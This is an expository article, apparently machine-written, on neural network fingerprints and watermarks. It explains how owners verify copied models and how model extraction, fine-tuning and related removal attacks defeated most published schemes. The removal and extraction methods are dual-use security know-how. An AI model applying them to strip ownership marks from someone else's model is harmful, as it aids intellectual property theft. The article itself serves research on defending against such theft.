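# Model Extraction and the Robustness of Model Fingerprints

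## Modified copies, extracted copies and what a fingerprint tests

A model fingerprint is a test that lets the owner of an AI model check whether another model was derived from it. The owner sends a set of secret inputs to the suspect model and compares its answers with the original's. If enough answers match, the owner has evidence of copying.

The motive for copying a model is mostly economic, since copying takes much less data, computation and expert labour than training. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cited a Google model whose hardware cost 61,000 dollars per training run, and added that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. As examples of disputes over copying, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, cite one over the open models Llama-3-V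 and MiniCPM-V, and Anthropic's allegation that other developers trained models on the answers of its model Claude.

Owners would rather prevent copying than prove it afterwards, but prevention is hard for anyone who sells access to a model. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a thief's queries can look just like a customer's. An owner who makes the model's answers less precise to hinder thieves therefore also gives customers a worse product. A fingerprint offers attribution and a basis for legal action, but it does not prevent copying.

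### How verification works

The source model is the owner's original. A surrogate model is derived from it, while a reference model is trained for the same task without using it. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) defines a fingerprint as a pair of procedures for telling surrogates from reference models. The first generates secret inputs and records the source model's answers as a verification key. The second sends the same inputs to a suspect model and measures how often its answers match the key.

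The owner declares a suspect model a surrogate if its match rate is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. If the threshold is too low, the test produces false matches, identifying reference models as surrogates. If it is too high, the test misses real surrogates. To judge a test without choosing a single threshold, researchers often use ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen reference model. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

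An owner can obtain a fingerprint in two ways. A passive fingerprint relies on quirks the model already has and leaves the model unchanged. An embedded fingerprint is a signal that the owner trains into the model, such as a fixed wrong answer to a strange picture. This signal is a watermark, and it serves as a fingerprint when the owner uses it to identify a model. The owner has to embed it before release, and doing so may reduce the model's quality. Usage of these terms varies. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies "model fingerprinting" to any method for verifying a model's identity or provenance and distinguishes it from text watermarking.

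The test also depends on the owner's access to the suspect model. An owner with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, while one with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Owners usually have only black-box access when a rival runs the model on its own servers.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a passive test for whether a suspect language model derives from a source model. The test collects the suspect's responses to ordinary prompts and computes how probable each word is under the source model and under several public reference models. A small neural network is trained to turn these probabilities into a score for how much closer the suspect is to the source model than to the reference models. With the threshold set to allow 3% false matches, the test identified every derivative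 of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 54% of the derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Two routes to a surrogate

Model modification starts from the source model's weights. The attacker may have downloaded them under a licence, bought them or stolen them, and then alters them enough to pass the result off as new work. Fine-tuning continues training on more data. Pruning deletes weights, quantization stores them at lower numerical precision, and merging combines them with the weights of another model. These methods all take much less compute than training from scratch, and they all start with a network that already contains anything the owner embedded in it.

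Model extraction starts from random weights or those of an unrelated model. The attacker sends inputs to the source model, stores the answers and trains the new model to reproduce them, so only the answers are transferred. Extraction uses distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is legitimate whenever the teacher's owner permits it. Extraction needs only black-box access, so it works against a model whose weights have never left the owner's servers. An attacker who has the weights can also extract the model by running it and recording its answers.

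How much the student can learn from each query depends on what the answer contains. An image classifier may return only its top label ("cat"), the label with a confidence score, the few highest scores, the full list of probabilities, or the raw numbers used to compute them. A full list tells the student more than the label does, for example that the picture looked 70% like a cat and 25% like a dog. Returning less may protect owners less than they hope. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on an image classifier's answers to about 130,000 queries. The classifier itself had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their larger student put the right label among its top five guesses for 84.8% of test images when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities, and for 85.0% when it saw only the five highest. The same network trained on human labels for the query images reached 83.5%.

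Extraction can also take few queries. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the source model had an accuracy of 95.75%. A student trained on 4,000 labels from the source model, plus the remaining training images without labels, reached 93.29%. With only 250 labels, it reached 87.98%.

Language models usually return only text, so the student gets a single word sampled from the teacher's probabilities at each step, not the probabilities themselves. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies extraction under this restriction, with students such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 learning from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, by default from 1,000 queries. The simplest attack in the paper fine-tunes the student directly on the teacher's responses. Because the responses are text, an attacker can also use software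 to paraphrase them, or translate them into French and back, before training.

Attackers also differ in what they want from a copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, from fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the source model, including its mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants a good product, since copying the source's mistakes has no benefit, but an attacker who wants to practice other attacks on the copy needs fidelity. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

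A functionally equivalent copy would carry every fingerprint that depends on answers, since it would also agree on the secret inputs. Learning from queries does not get that far. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the extractor the exact training set and still measured a fidelity of only 93.4% on test images. On uniformly random inputs it fell to 60.2%. The ordinary randomness of training is enough to make two networks diverge, and they diverge most on unusual inputs, which is where many fingerprints place their secret queries. (The same paper does recover a network's function almost exactly by a direct calculation of its weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer and with access to very precise raw outputs.)

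### One hundred trigger images

A watermark from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, shows the difference between the two routes. They took 100 abstract images that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave each a random secret label, such as "automobile". They then trained a classifier on these trigger images together with the normal pictures. The marked model gave the secret label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model did so for 7. The marked model also classified normal test pictures as well as the unmarked one, with 93.81% accuracy against 93.42%.

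Seven is about what chance would produce. With ten classes, a model that was not trained on the triggers should match one in ten, and *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) subtracts this chance rate, one over the number of classes, in its description of verification. For 100 independent guesses, the average is 10 matches and the standard deviation is 3, so under a normal approximation 5% of models would score above roughly 15. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured nearly the same threshold in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a comparison of watermarks and attacks on them. They tested 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models against randomly generated trigger sets and obtained 15.04% for this scheme. A false match for one innocent model in twenty is a lot if the match is used to accuse someone. An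 owner could instead require at least 25 matches, which guessing would produce about once in 75,000 models.

An attacker who fine-tunes the marked model starts from weights that already produce all 100 secret answers, and training on ordinary pictures puts little pressure on the network to change them. Adi and colleagues tested fine-tuning with as much data and for as long as the original training. Models trained with the triggers from the start kept roughly all of their secret answers through four varieties of fine-tuning. The mark was weaker when they added the triggers to a finished model, and on the 100-class version of the task, one variety of fine-tuning removed much of it.

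An extractor instead sends the source model 50,000 ordinary pictures, records its answers and trains a new network to minimise the average disagreement over those pictures. None of them is a trigger image, so the new network's response to an abstract image depends on its random starting point and what it learned about cats and trucks. Nothing in the training pushes it to label that particular image "automobile", so it should match about 10 triggers in 100, as a reference model would, even if the attacker doesn't know that a watermark exists.

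Jia and colleagues make the same point with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should output 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a watermark that makes the output always 1 when the second number is −1, a value no ordinary input can take. One unit in the marked network serves both the task and the watermark. On ordinary inputs, this network computes exactly the sum minus 1, then rounds. A student trained on its answers to ordinary inputs learned nearly the same rule, 0.96 times the first number plus 1.08 times the second, minus 1. But when the second number is −1, the student's corresponding unit switches off and the total is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so the student outputs 0 and the watermark is lost. Sharing a unit between the task and the watermark was therefore not enough to transfer the watermark to the student.

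Real networks behave similarly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues trained a conventional watermark with a small patch of pixels as the trigger. It worked on 99.98% of trigger images in the source model and 0.31% in the extracted one, after subtracting the rate in unmarked models. Accuracy on normal digits fell only from 99.03% to 98.79%. On a set of spoken commands, the watermark's success rate fell from 98.67% to 3.55%. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed trigger watermarks using public data, without the original training set, the triggers or the model's weights.

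### What the owner can demand of the test

In the same comparison, Lukas and colleagues state two requirements. Robustness means that surrogates keep the mark, that is, their answers to the secret inputs stay approximately the same whatever the attacker does. Integrity means that models trained without access to the source model do not show the mark. Neither is much use alone, because a test that declared every model a surrogate would be perfectly robust, and one that never did would have perfect integrity.

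Their security game combines the two. It begins with two well-trained unmarked models. The owner embeds the watermark in one of them, and the attacker derives a surrogate from the marked model. A coin toss then decides whether the owner examines that surrogate or the second unmarked model, which the attacker never touched, and the owner has to work out which it is. The attacker wins if the owner does no better than chance, within a small margin. The surrogate must also remain useful, because otherwise an attacker could remove the watermark simply by ruining the model. In their experiments, Lukas and colleagues allowed an accuracy loss of at most five percentage points. A removal attack is any procedure that produces a usable surrogate in which the test no longer finds the mark.

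With the 100 triggers and a threshold of 15, the owner can easily identify a fine-tuned surrogate, because it matches nearly all the triggers while an unmarked model matches about ten. An extracted surrogate also matches about ten, so the owner will call either model innocent about 95 times in 100. That verdict is right for the unmarked model but wrong for the surrogate, so the owner's overall success rate is one half.

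Whether this counts as a defeat depends on the threat model, which states what is assumed about the attacker's access, resources and goals. A threat model has to limit the attacker somehow, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited correct labels could train an independent model from scratch, and no fingerprint should identify that model. Adi and colleagues limited time. Their proof that the watermark cannot be removed assumes that the attacker has much less time than it takes to train an accurate model. Extraction trains a whole new network, so the proof mostly doesn't cover it. They acknowledged that one could instead allow unlimited computation and restrict the correct labels. Lukas and colleagues restricted labels for their fingerprint, and extraction is clearly an attack under that limit, because the attacker gets the missing labels from the source model. They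 explicitly include extraction among the removal attacks and note that earlier work on fingerprints had not.

The second limit seems closer to what owners worry about. Labels and data are a large part of what they paid for, and a thief who uses as much computation as a full training run still gets them for the price of the queries. Many designers, though, have not said which limit they meant. Of the eleven watermarking schemes in the 2021 comparison, seven came from papers that did not specify whether robustness covered extraction, one assumed a limit on the attacker's running time, and three claimed to withstand any removal attack.

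Definitions of a derived model still differ in 2026. Yang and colleagues name fine-tuning, quantization and merging as examples of how one model derives from another, and do not mention distillation. Huang and colleagues count a model as derived if it results from modification or distillation. Under the narrower reading, a student trained on 50,000 stolen answers may not count as a surrogate, in which case a fingerprint that misses it has not failed. It is also an open question whether "any removal attack" should include extraction.

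## Early neural network watermarks and the 2021 test of their robustness

The designers of the first neural network watermarks gave little thought to extraction because they were worried about a different kind of theft. By 2017, researchers were sharing trained networks through public collections such as Model Zoo. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) thought that marketplaces might follow, where developers would sell networks much as they sell phone apps. Every buyer would have the weights, and the obvious worry was that one would modify them, so Uchida and colleagues put the watermark in the weights.

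### A message in the weights

An image network contains layers of small filters, which are grids of numbers that the network slides across a picture to detect features. Uchida and colleagues averaged the filters in one layer into a single list of numbers, w₁ to w_M, because a thief can reorder the filters without changing the network's behaviour if they adjust the next layer to match. The owner keeps a secret table X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the matching entry in that bit's row and adds the products. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

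To write the message, the owner trains the network on two goals at once:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ E_R(w)

Here E₀ is the ordinary classification error, and E_R is a penalty that grows as the readings move away from the message:

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

Here bⱼ is the intended bit, and yⱼ is the total for row j after a function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The factor λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much the penalty counts. Training can meet both goals because a large network has many sets of weights that classify about equally well, and the penalty only steers training towards one that also contains the message.

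The watermark had almost no effect on accuracy. With 256 bits in a layer whose list had 576 numbers, the network misclassified 7.97% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. Changing the weights of a finished network directly raised the error to 10.57%, even in the mildest setting that made all 256 bits readable. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) says the message can have more bits than there are available weights. But Uchida and colleagues found that the test error or the penalty rose when the message was longer than the list, and advised keeping it shorter.

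They expected two attacks, fine-tuning and compression, and described fine-tuning as the greatest possible modification to a network. All 256 bits were still readable after fine-tuning, even when the network had first been trained on a different set of pictures. Pruning 65% of the marked layer's weights caused no errors, and pruning 80% caused two. Writing a second 256-bit watermark over the first flipped 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest of three layers and 0.4% in the largest. They left that problem to future work, along with an attack they thought could be severe, in which the attacker converts the network into one of a different shape with the same behaviour.

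Their paper discusses distillation only as a way for an owner without the original labels to embed a mark, by continuing to train the network on its own predictions. They do not discuss a thief who trains a new network on those predictions. Their attacker starts from the marked weights and mostly keeps the architecture, although they never state this restriction.

### Secret pictures

Reading a message from the weights requires white-box access to the suspect model, but checking a trigger watermark, like the 100 abstract images of Adi and colleagues, requires only the model's answers. Zhang, Molloy and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger. Content triggers are otherwise ordinary pictures with a fixed visible marking, such as a word or a logo. Noise triggers are pictures overlaid with a fixed pattern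 of random noise. Unrelated triggers are pictures from outside the task, such as cars for a network that classifies animals. All triggers of one kind share a single wrong label, whereas Adi and colleagues drew a random label for each image. A network marked with Content or Noise triggers learns a rule that applies to new pictures with the same marking, while a network marked with the abstract images has to memorise a fixed list.

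Adi and colleagues also had a buyer in mind, in their case a customer who resells a network in breach of the licence. They considered fine-tuning the most probable attack because it is common practice and needs less data and computation than training from scratch. Besides the fine-tuning described above, they tested moving the marked network to a new task. A CIFAR-10 classifier still gave 72% of the secret labels after retraining on STL-10, another image dataset. A classifier for the much larger ImageNet dataset gave 24% after retraining on CIFAR-10, while guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%. To run these checks, they had to put the original output layer back on the network, which an owner who can only query a suspect model cannot do.

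One test simulated a thief who adds a second set of 100 triggers and claims to be the owner. After further fine-tuning, the original triggers still worked but the thief's had largely faded, which made it possible to tell the two sets apart. The owner should also publish a sealed record of the triggers in advance, because otherwise anyone could collect a network's odd answers afterwards and call them a watermark.

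Adi and colleagues effectively excluded extraction by limiting the attacker's time. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning and pruning but dismissed extraction because it would take too many queries. According to Shafieinejad and colleagues, Zhang's group relied on an earlier experiment in which copying a two-layer network through its public interface took about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, copying VGG-16, a standard image network of the time with 138 million parameters, would take nearly 14 billion queries. Guo and Potkonjak, who proposed a similar watermark in 2018, argued that an attacker with enough resources to train a replacement would have built their own model.

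### Extraction against the trigger marks

Shafieinejad and colleagues tested the cost argument. They marked networks with a visible word, with noise and with abstract images, and gave the owner and the attacker half of the training pictures each. The attacker had no labels and got them by querying the marked network. For a network with more than a million parameters, the attack needed 20,000 to 30,000 queries, far fewer than one per parameter. They noted that limiting each customer's queries would hardly stop an attack of that size.

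On handwritten digits, the marked networks gave the secret label for nearly all triggers. The extracted networks did so for only 9.6%, 8.5% and 8.6% of triggers, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. Extraction took 3.6 to 5 minutes, compared with 2.6 to 3.5 minutes for training the marked networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by up to 3.7 points, and extraction took about two and a half to four hours, again somewhat longer than the original training.

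The match rates on CIFAR-10 were 8.1% for the visible word, 3.4% for noise and 20% for abstract images. The authors describe the marks as fully removed, which is too strong for the abstract images. With 100 triggers and ten classes, guessing produces 20 or more matches only about once in 500 tries. An owner with a threshold of 15 matches would still have identified that copy, though one who required 25 would have missed it. The authors suggest that some of the watermark may remain because marked networks with lower accuracy passed on more of it, and each of theirs was trained on only half of the training images.

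An attacker who also has the weights can work faster. Strong regularization, which pushes the weights towards zero, combined with fine-tuning on the network's own labels, reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 20 to 33 minutes. A small classifier could also recognise marked networks from their weights and internal activity. After training on 294 digit networks, it sorted 33 others into marked and unmarked without a mistake. An attacker could use such a classifier to check whether there is a mark to remove and when it has gone, although training hundreds of example networks takes little compute only when the task is small.

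### A mark in the answers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) is an early watermarking scheme designed with model extraction in mind. Because the thief trains the stolen network, the owner cannot put a mark into the training run directly. *DAWN* instead uses the thief's own queries to carry the mark into training.

DAWN alters the answers customers receive and leaves the model itself unchanged. It returns a wrong label for a small share of queries, under 0.5% in the main setting. A secret key and the picture together determine which queries get a wrong label and what that label is, so the same picture always gets the same response. A client who sends 50,000 pictures would receive fewer than 250 wrong labels and, unaware of them, would train on all 50,000. A large enough network memorises the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the pictures with wrong labels become the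 trigger set. Since every client sends different pictures, the trigger set also identifies which account the thief used.

A partial match is enough for the owner to identify a copy. With 256 classes and 70 triggers, a rule that accepts 14 matches would flag an unrelated model with a probability below 2⁻⁶⁴, provided that model does no better than random guessing. In their tests, students trained in the ordinary way usually learned nearly all of a 250-picture watermark. Shrinking the student removed the watermark but also ruined its accuracy. Some forms of regularization lowered the match rate in small networks but made their accuracy unstable.

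DAWN gives honest customers wrong answers at the same rate as thieves, because it cannot tell them apart. This lowered accuracy by between 0.03 and 0.5 percentage points. The scheme also assumes that the thief takes each answer as true. Someone who asks about slightly different versions of the same picture might notice that one answer disagrees with the others, so Szyller and colleagues proposed treating similar pictures the same way.

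### Eleven schemes against one attacker

By 2021 most designers had tested their schemes against a few attacks they chose themselves, so the results weren't comparable. Lukas and colleagues implemented eleven schemes in a single toolbox, along with a large collection of attacks drawn from 29 methods in the literature and some new ones.

Four of the eleven schemes use triggers that do not depend on the model: the abstract images of Adi and colleagues and the three kinds from Zhang and colleagues. Three others use the model to choose their triggers. Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks start from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, and the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues ties the triggers to features that the network also needs for its ordinary task. The remaining four are DAWN and three schemes that need white-box access. Of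 those three, DeepMarks and the scheme of Uchida and colleagues write the watermark into the weights, and DeepSigns writes it into a layer's internal activity.

They sorted the attacks into model modification, model extraction and input preprocessing, which leaves the stolen network unchanged but alters the input images, for example by blurring them, to try to disrupt the triggers. They assumed the attacker had unlimited computing power but correct labels for at most a third of the data.

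They needed a decision threshold for each scheme, but most of the original papers gave no method for setting one. They set each threshold at the level that 5% of unmarked models would exceed, the same method that gave 15% for the abstract images, and used 20 unmarked models for ImageNet. For the Uchida scheme, this gave 58% of the message bits on both datasets. That is about what chance predicts, since an unmarked network should match 50 of 100 random bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5, which puts the 5% level at about 58. Other thresholds were less predictable. The threshold for Noise was 49% on CIFAR-10 but only 2% on ImageNet, so an owner cannot reuse a threshold from one task on another.

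A successful attack had to remove the watermark within the five-point limit on lost accuracy. For every pairing of a scheme and an attack, the researchers tried several settings on each side and reported the Nash equilibrium, the pair of settings where neither side gains by changing only its own. This prevented a scheme from failing only because its settings were chosen carelessly.

The 5% false-match rate favours the owner, since more of the attacks would succeed under a stricter threshold. The attacker benefits from the five-point allowance, but in most cases needed much less.

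### Which attacks removed the marks

None of the eleven schemes survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme reduced the surrogate's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark and by at most two for the others.

Input preprocessing was the weakest category of attack. Blurring or reconstructing the pictures defeated the abstract images and Noise on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and in many other cases only lowered the match rate. DeepSigns failed in this category because shuffling the units inside a layer made its message unreadable. The authors always applied this shuffling, since it takes almost no time and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

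Extraction was the most effective category of attack against most of the schemes. The table shows two of its forms. In retraining, a new network with the source model's architecture starts from random weights and is trained on the source model's outputs. In transfer learning, the attacker starts from a public network trained on other pictures. The thresholds are the match rates an owner needs to declare a network a surrogate.

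| Scheme | Location of the mark | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet | Survived retraining on | Survived transfer learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | Triggers | 15.0% | 0.7% | Neither | Neither |
| Content (Zhang and colleagues) | Triggers | 7.2% | 0.2% | Neither | Neither |
| Noise (Zhang and colleagues) | Triggers | 48.7% | 2.3% | Neither | ImageNet |
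| Unrelated (Zhang and colleagues) | Triggers | 14.9% | 0.7% | Neither | Neither |
| Entangled watermark (Jia and colleagues) | Triggers | 5.2% | 16.4% | Both | Neither |
| Frontier Stitching | Triggers | 53.3% | 71.6% | ImageNet | Neither |
| Blackmarks | Triggers | 62.3% | 80.7% | Neither | ImageNet |
| Uchida and colleagues | Weights | 58.0% | 58.2% | Neither | Neither |
| DeepMarks | Weights | 39.6% | 31.8% | Neither | Neither |
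| DeepSigns | Internal activity | 52.5% | 58.5% | Neither | Neither |
| DAWN (Szyller and colleagues) | Answers | 16.4% | 0.6% | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |

Two of these entries disagree with the summary by Lukas and colleagues. They write that transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as surviving it there. They also write that Blackmarks survived retraining, but the detailed results list it as removed. The overall verdict does not depend on either entry, because other extraction attacks removed both marks. Adversarial training from scratch removed Blackmarks, and an attack that averages the answers to several altered versions of each picture removed DAWN on both datasets. The averaging attack exploits the weakness that Szyller and colleagues had tried to fix by treating similar pictures alike.

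No single attack removed all eleven watermarks on ImageNet, but combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers, removed all of them on both datasets.

The entangled watermark, which was designed to survive extraction, did best. It carried over to retrained copies with the same architecture on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the student had a different architecture, the mark survived on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Transfer learning removed it on both. The paper suggests that the mark sits in the source model's low-level features, such as edge and texture detectors. A student that starts from another network already has its own low-level features and doesn't need to learn the marked ones.

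Modification attacks removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet. (An attacker must first extract a copy of a model protected by DAWN, since the mark exists only in copies.) Some of the successful attacks were new. The Uchida mark withstood every other modification attack, but shifting the filters slightly against their average and then fine-tuning the network removed it. Most of these schemes therefore failed even under the narrow threat model that their designers had in mind. The entangled watermark on ImageNet was an important exception, because only extraction removed it.

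### What extraction cost

An old objection is that a watermark need not withstand extraction if extraction takes as many resources as training a model, because a thief would then gain little from it. Lukas and colleagues measured the time and data that extraction requires. They ran each experiment on a single graphics processor of the same type, which rented for 43 cents an hour.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
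|---|---|---|
| Training a model from scratch | 1 hour | 100 hours, 43 dollars |
| Extraction by transfer learning | About 40% of that time | 23 hours, about 10 dollars |
| Unlabelled pictures needed, retraining | About 20,000 | At least 500,000 |
| Unlabelled pictures needed, transfer learning | About 5,000 | At least 500,000 |
| Size of the full training set | 50,000 | 1.28 million |

The objection fails for these classifiers as an argument about computing power, because ten dollars is too little to deter an attacker. The time limit that Adi and colleagues placed on their attacker also no longer rules out extraction wherever good public networks exist, since an attacker who starts from one gets an accurate ImageNet model in less than a quarter of the training time.

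Data is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Half a million ImageNet pictures is about 40% of the training set, and they have to come from the right domain. When the pictures used for extraction came from a different collection, nearly all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the attack could not produce an accurate surrogate at all. The main experiments generously gave the extraction attacker the whole training set without its labels, and the figures in the table come from a separate test of how much less data would be enough. A model with rare inputs, such as scans of an uncommon disease, may therefore have some protection that a classifier for everyday objects lacks.

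The calculation also leaves out what the owner charges for answers. If the owner charged one dollar per thousand pictures, the 500,000 answers would cost 500 dollars, or fifty times the computing bill. That is still far less than it would cost to collect and label more than a million pictures. The thief saves mainly on labels, because the source model labels the pictures for them. Shafieinejad and colleagues had already pointed out that Guo and Potkonjak overlook this saving when they argue that a capable attacker would build their own model.

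A thief who holds the weights can modify the model instead of extracting a new one. Modification generally took much less time than extraction and needed less data, and it removed some marks in negligible time. Such a thief would turn to extraction mainly when modification fails. A thief with only query access cannot modify the model, so the relevant comparison is between extraction and building a model without the owner's labels.

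### Guidelines for testing a watermark

Lukas and colleagues end with a minimal checklist for anyone who claims that a watermark is robust. It asks for tests on both a small dataset and one with large images and many classes, because robustness on CIFAR-10 did not predict robustness on ImageNet, or the reverse. Watermarks were generally harder to remove on ImageNet. The checklist also asks researchers to report how much data and how many correct labels the attacker used, and to explain how they set the decision threshold, since a robustness claim can't be falsified without one. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of setting the threshold empirically, which is that the owner must train many unmarked models.

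To treat owner and attacker fairly, designers should also list every setting that either can vary, judge the scheme at the equilibrium between them, and report how long embedding and removal take compared with training. For all the schemes, embedding took no more than about 20% of the training time on CIFAR-10 and under 2% on ImageNet.

The last item concerns accuracy. For Content and the entangled watermark, the authors noticed that the marked model sometimes stopped recognising one class altogether. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so reporting only the average makes the watermark look almost harmless, even though the loss matters to a customer who needs that class. They recommend reporting accuracy class by class.

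None of the checklist's items requires a test to include extraction, so a designer could satisfy them all with modification attacks alone. The authors make that demand elsewhere, when they criticise earlier work for testing against weak attackers that do not adapt and offer their toolbox as the attacker that new schemes should withstand. Given their own results, they should have put extraction on the checklist.

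### A proof about weights

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a stronger guarantee for weight-based marks in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, proving that fine-tuning leaves one kind intact. They use a modified Fourier transform to split each filter into frequency components, as one can split a sound into low and high notes. If the input to the layer contains only low frequencies, then gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, does not change certain components of the filter. The owner writes the fingerprint into those components.

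They also prove that these components change predictably when someone rescales or reorders the weights, so an owner can allow for the kind of shuffling that defeated DeepSigns. This goes well beyond the 2017 evidence from Uchida and colleagues, who could report only that their message had survived the fine-tuning runs they tried. However, the condition on the layer's input is strict, and how much of the guarantee holds in practice will depend on how nearly real layers meet it. The theorem also covers only changes made by gradient descent. It does not guarantee protection against direct shifts to the filters, which were part of the attack that removed the Uchida mark.

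The proof does not cover extraction, because it concerns weights that an extracted model never receives. The student starts with its own filters, either random or taken from a public network, and gradient descent preserves whatever those filters contain. Lukas and colleagues observed that the owner's key in the Uchida scheme requires a layer of a particular shape. If the thief picks another architecture, the student may have no such layer in which to look for the watermark.

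An owner who fears extraction needs a test that relies on what a student model learns from the original model's answers. Lukas and colleagues found one such approach promising, a fingerprint that two of them had helped design. It uses conferrable adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen because extracted copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes on them as the original, while independently trained models do not.

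## Conferrable adversarial examples, a fingerprint designed for extraction

Lukas and colleagues first posted this fingerprint in 2019 and published it in 2021. They describe it as the first passive defence designed specifically to withstand extraction. IPGuard, a slightly earlier passive fingerprint, also relied on carefully chosen images, but its designers tested it only on modified copies of a model. It failed on extracted copies, which is the problem the later fingerprint had to solve.

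### IPGuard and the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. Two networks that learned the same task agree on most ordinary pictures, but their boundaries differ slightly. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) therefore fingerprinted a network with 100 pictures close to its boundary and the labels the network gives them.

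To find such a picture, IPGuard starts from one that the network labels i, picks another label j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

Here Zᵢ is the raw score the network gives label i before scores become probabilities, the maximum is over all labels except i and j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum reaches zero when label j leads label i by at least k and no third label scores higher than i. The picture then lies on j's side of the boundary between i and j, at a distance that depends on k. If k is too small, a little fine-tuning can move the boundary past the picture and change its label, but if k is too large, the picture sits so deep in j's region that unrelated networks also label it j.

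The search cannot reduce the network's accuracy, because it does not change the network, and it works on old models that the owner can no longer retrain. Finding 100 pictures took 38 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about two hours on ImageNet, where a standard method that looks for the smallest possible change took 34 hours.

On CIFAR-10, fifteen fine-tuned, partly retrained or pruned copies matched the source model on 71% to 100% of the images. Fifty networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights matched it on at most 9%, so any threshold between 9% and 71% separated the two groups.

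None of those copies came from extraction. Cao and colleagues list extraction among the ways to steal a model, but they require the test to be robust only to post-processing. For uniqueness, they require that the test not flag as a copy any classifier that is neither the source model nor a post-processed version of it. Taken literally, this means the test should not flag an extracted copy. Yet they describe distillation as a form of post-processing that might defeat IPGuard, and they leave extraction experiments to future work because of limited resources.

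Lukas and colleagues ran that experiment with their own implementation of IPGuard, comparing networks trained on the source model's outputs with reference models. On average, the extracted networks matched the source on 17.6% of the fingerprint pictures, and the reference models matched it on 16.3%. The ROC AUC was 0.63, not far above guessing. An extracted network learns to agree with the source on ordinary pictures, but the exact position of its decision boundary between them can still differ a lot.

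### The argument for counting extraction as removal

An owner who sells access to a model can hardly prevent extraction, so Lukas and colleagues want a way to recognise the copy afterwards. They cite earlier work in which attackers closely copied BERT, a widely used language model, at a fraction of the original cost.

They also argue that resistance to extraction matters when an attacker holds the model's weights, not only when the model is behind an interface. An attacker with the weights can still choose extraction, since anyone with more access can carry out every attack available to someone with less. A fingerprint that fails against extraction therefore also fails against a thief with the weights, even if its designer was worried only about stolen weights.

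We can assume that an attacker who sees more of a model can also do more only if the attackers have equal resources. Lukas and colleagues meet this condition by giving their attackers unlimited computing power. A designer could also coherently assume a thief who has the weights but only enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run. That assumption is hard to justify for image classifiers, since extraction can cost as little as ten dollars, but it becomes more plausible as training gets more expensive.

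They do limit the attacker's supply of correct labels, reasoning that an attacker with enough of them could train a model and would not need to steal one. They suggest that the attacker may have no reliable expert to ask, as with medical images, or may find human labeling too expensive. Zong, Chow and colleagues make a similar assumption about data in general in *IPRemover*.

A lack of labels is too narrow an explanation for why people steal models. Training also takes computing power and a long search for a good design, and a thief who has every label might still want to skip both. Cao and colleagues describe the motive more broadly, saying that an attacker has reason to steal a model whenever stealing and disguising it takes fewer resources than training one. Such an attacker could mix true labels with stolen ones.

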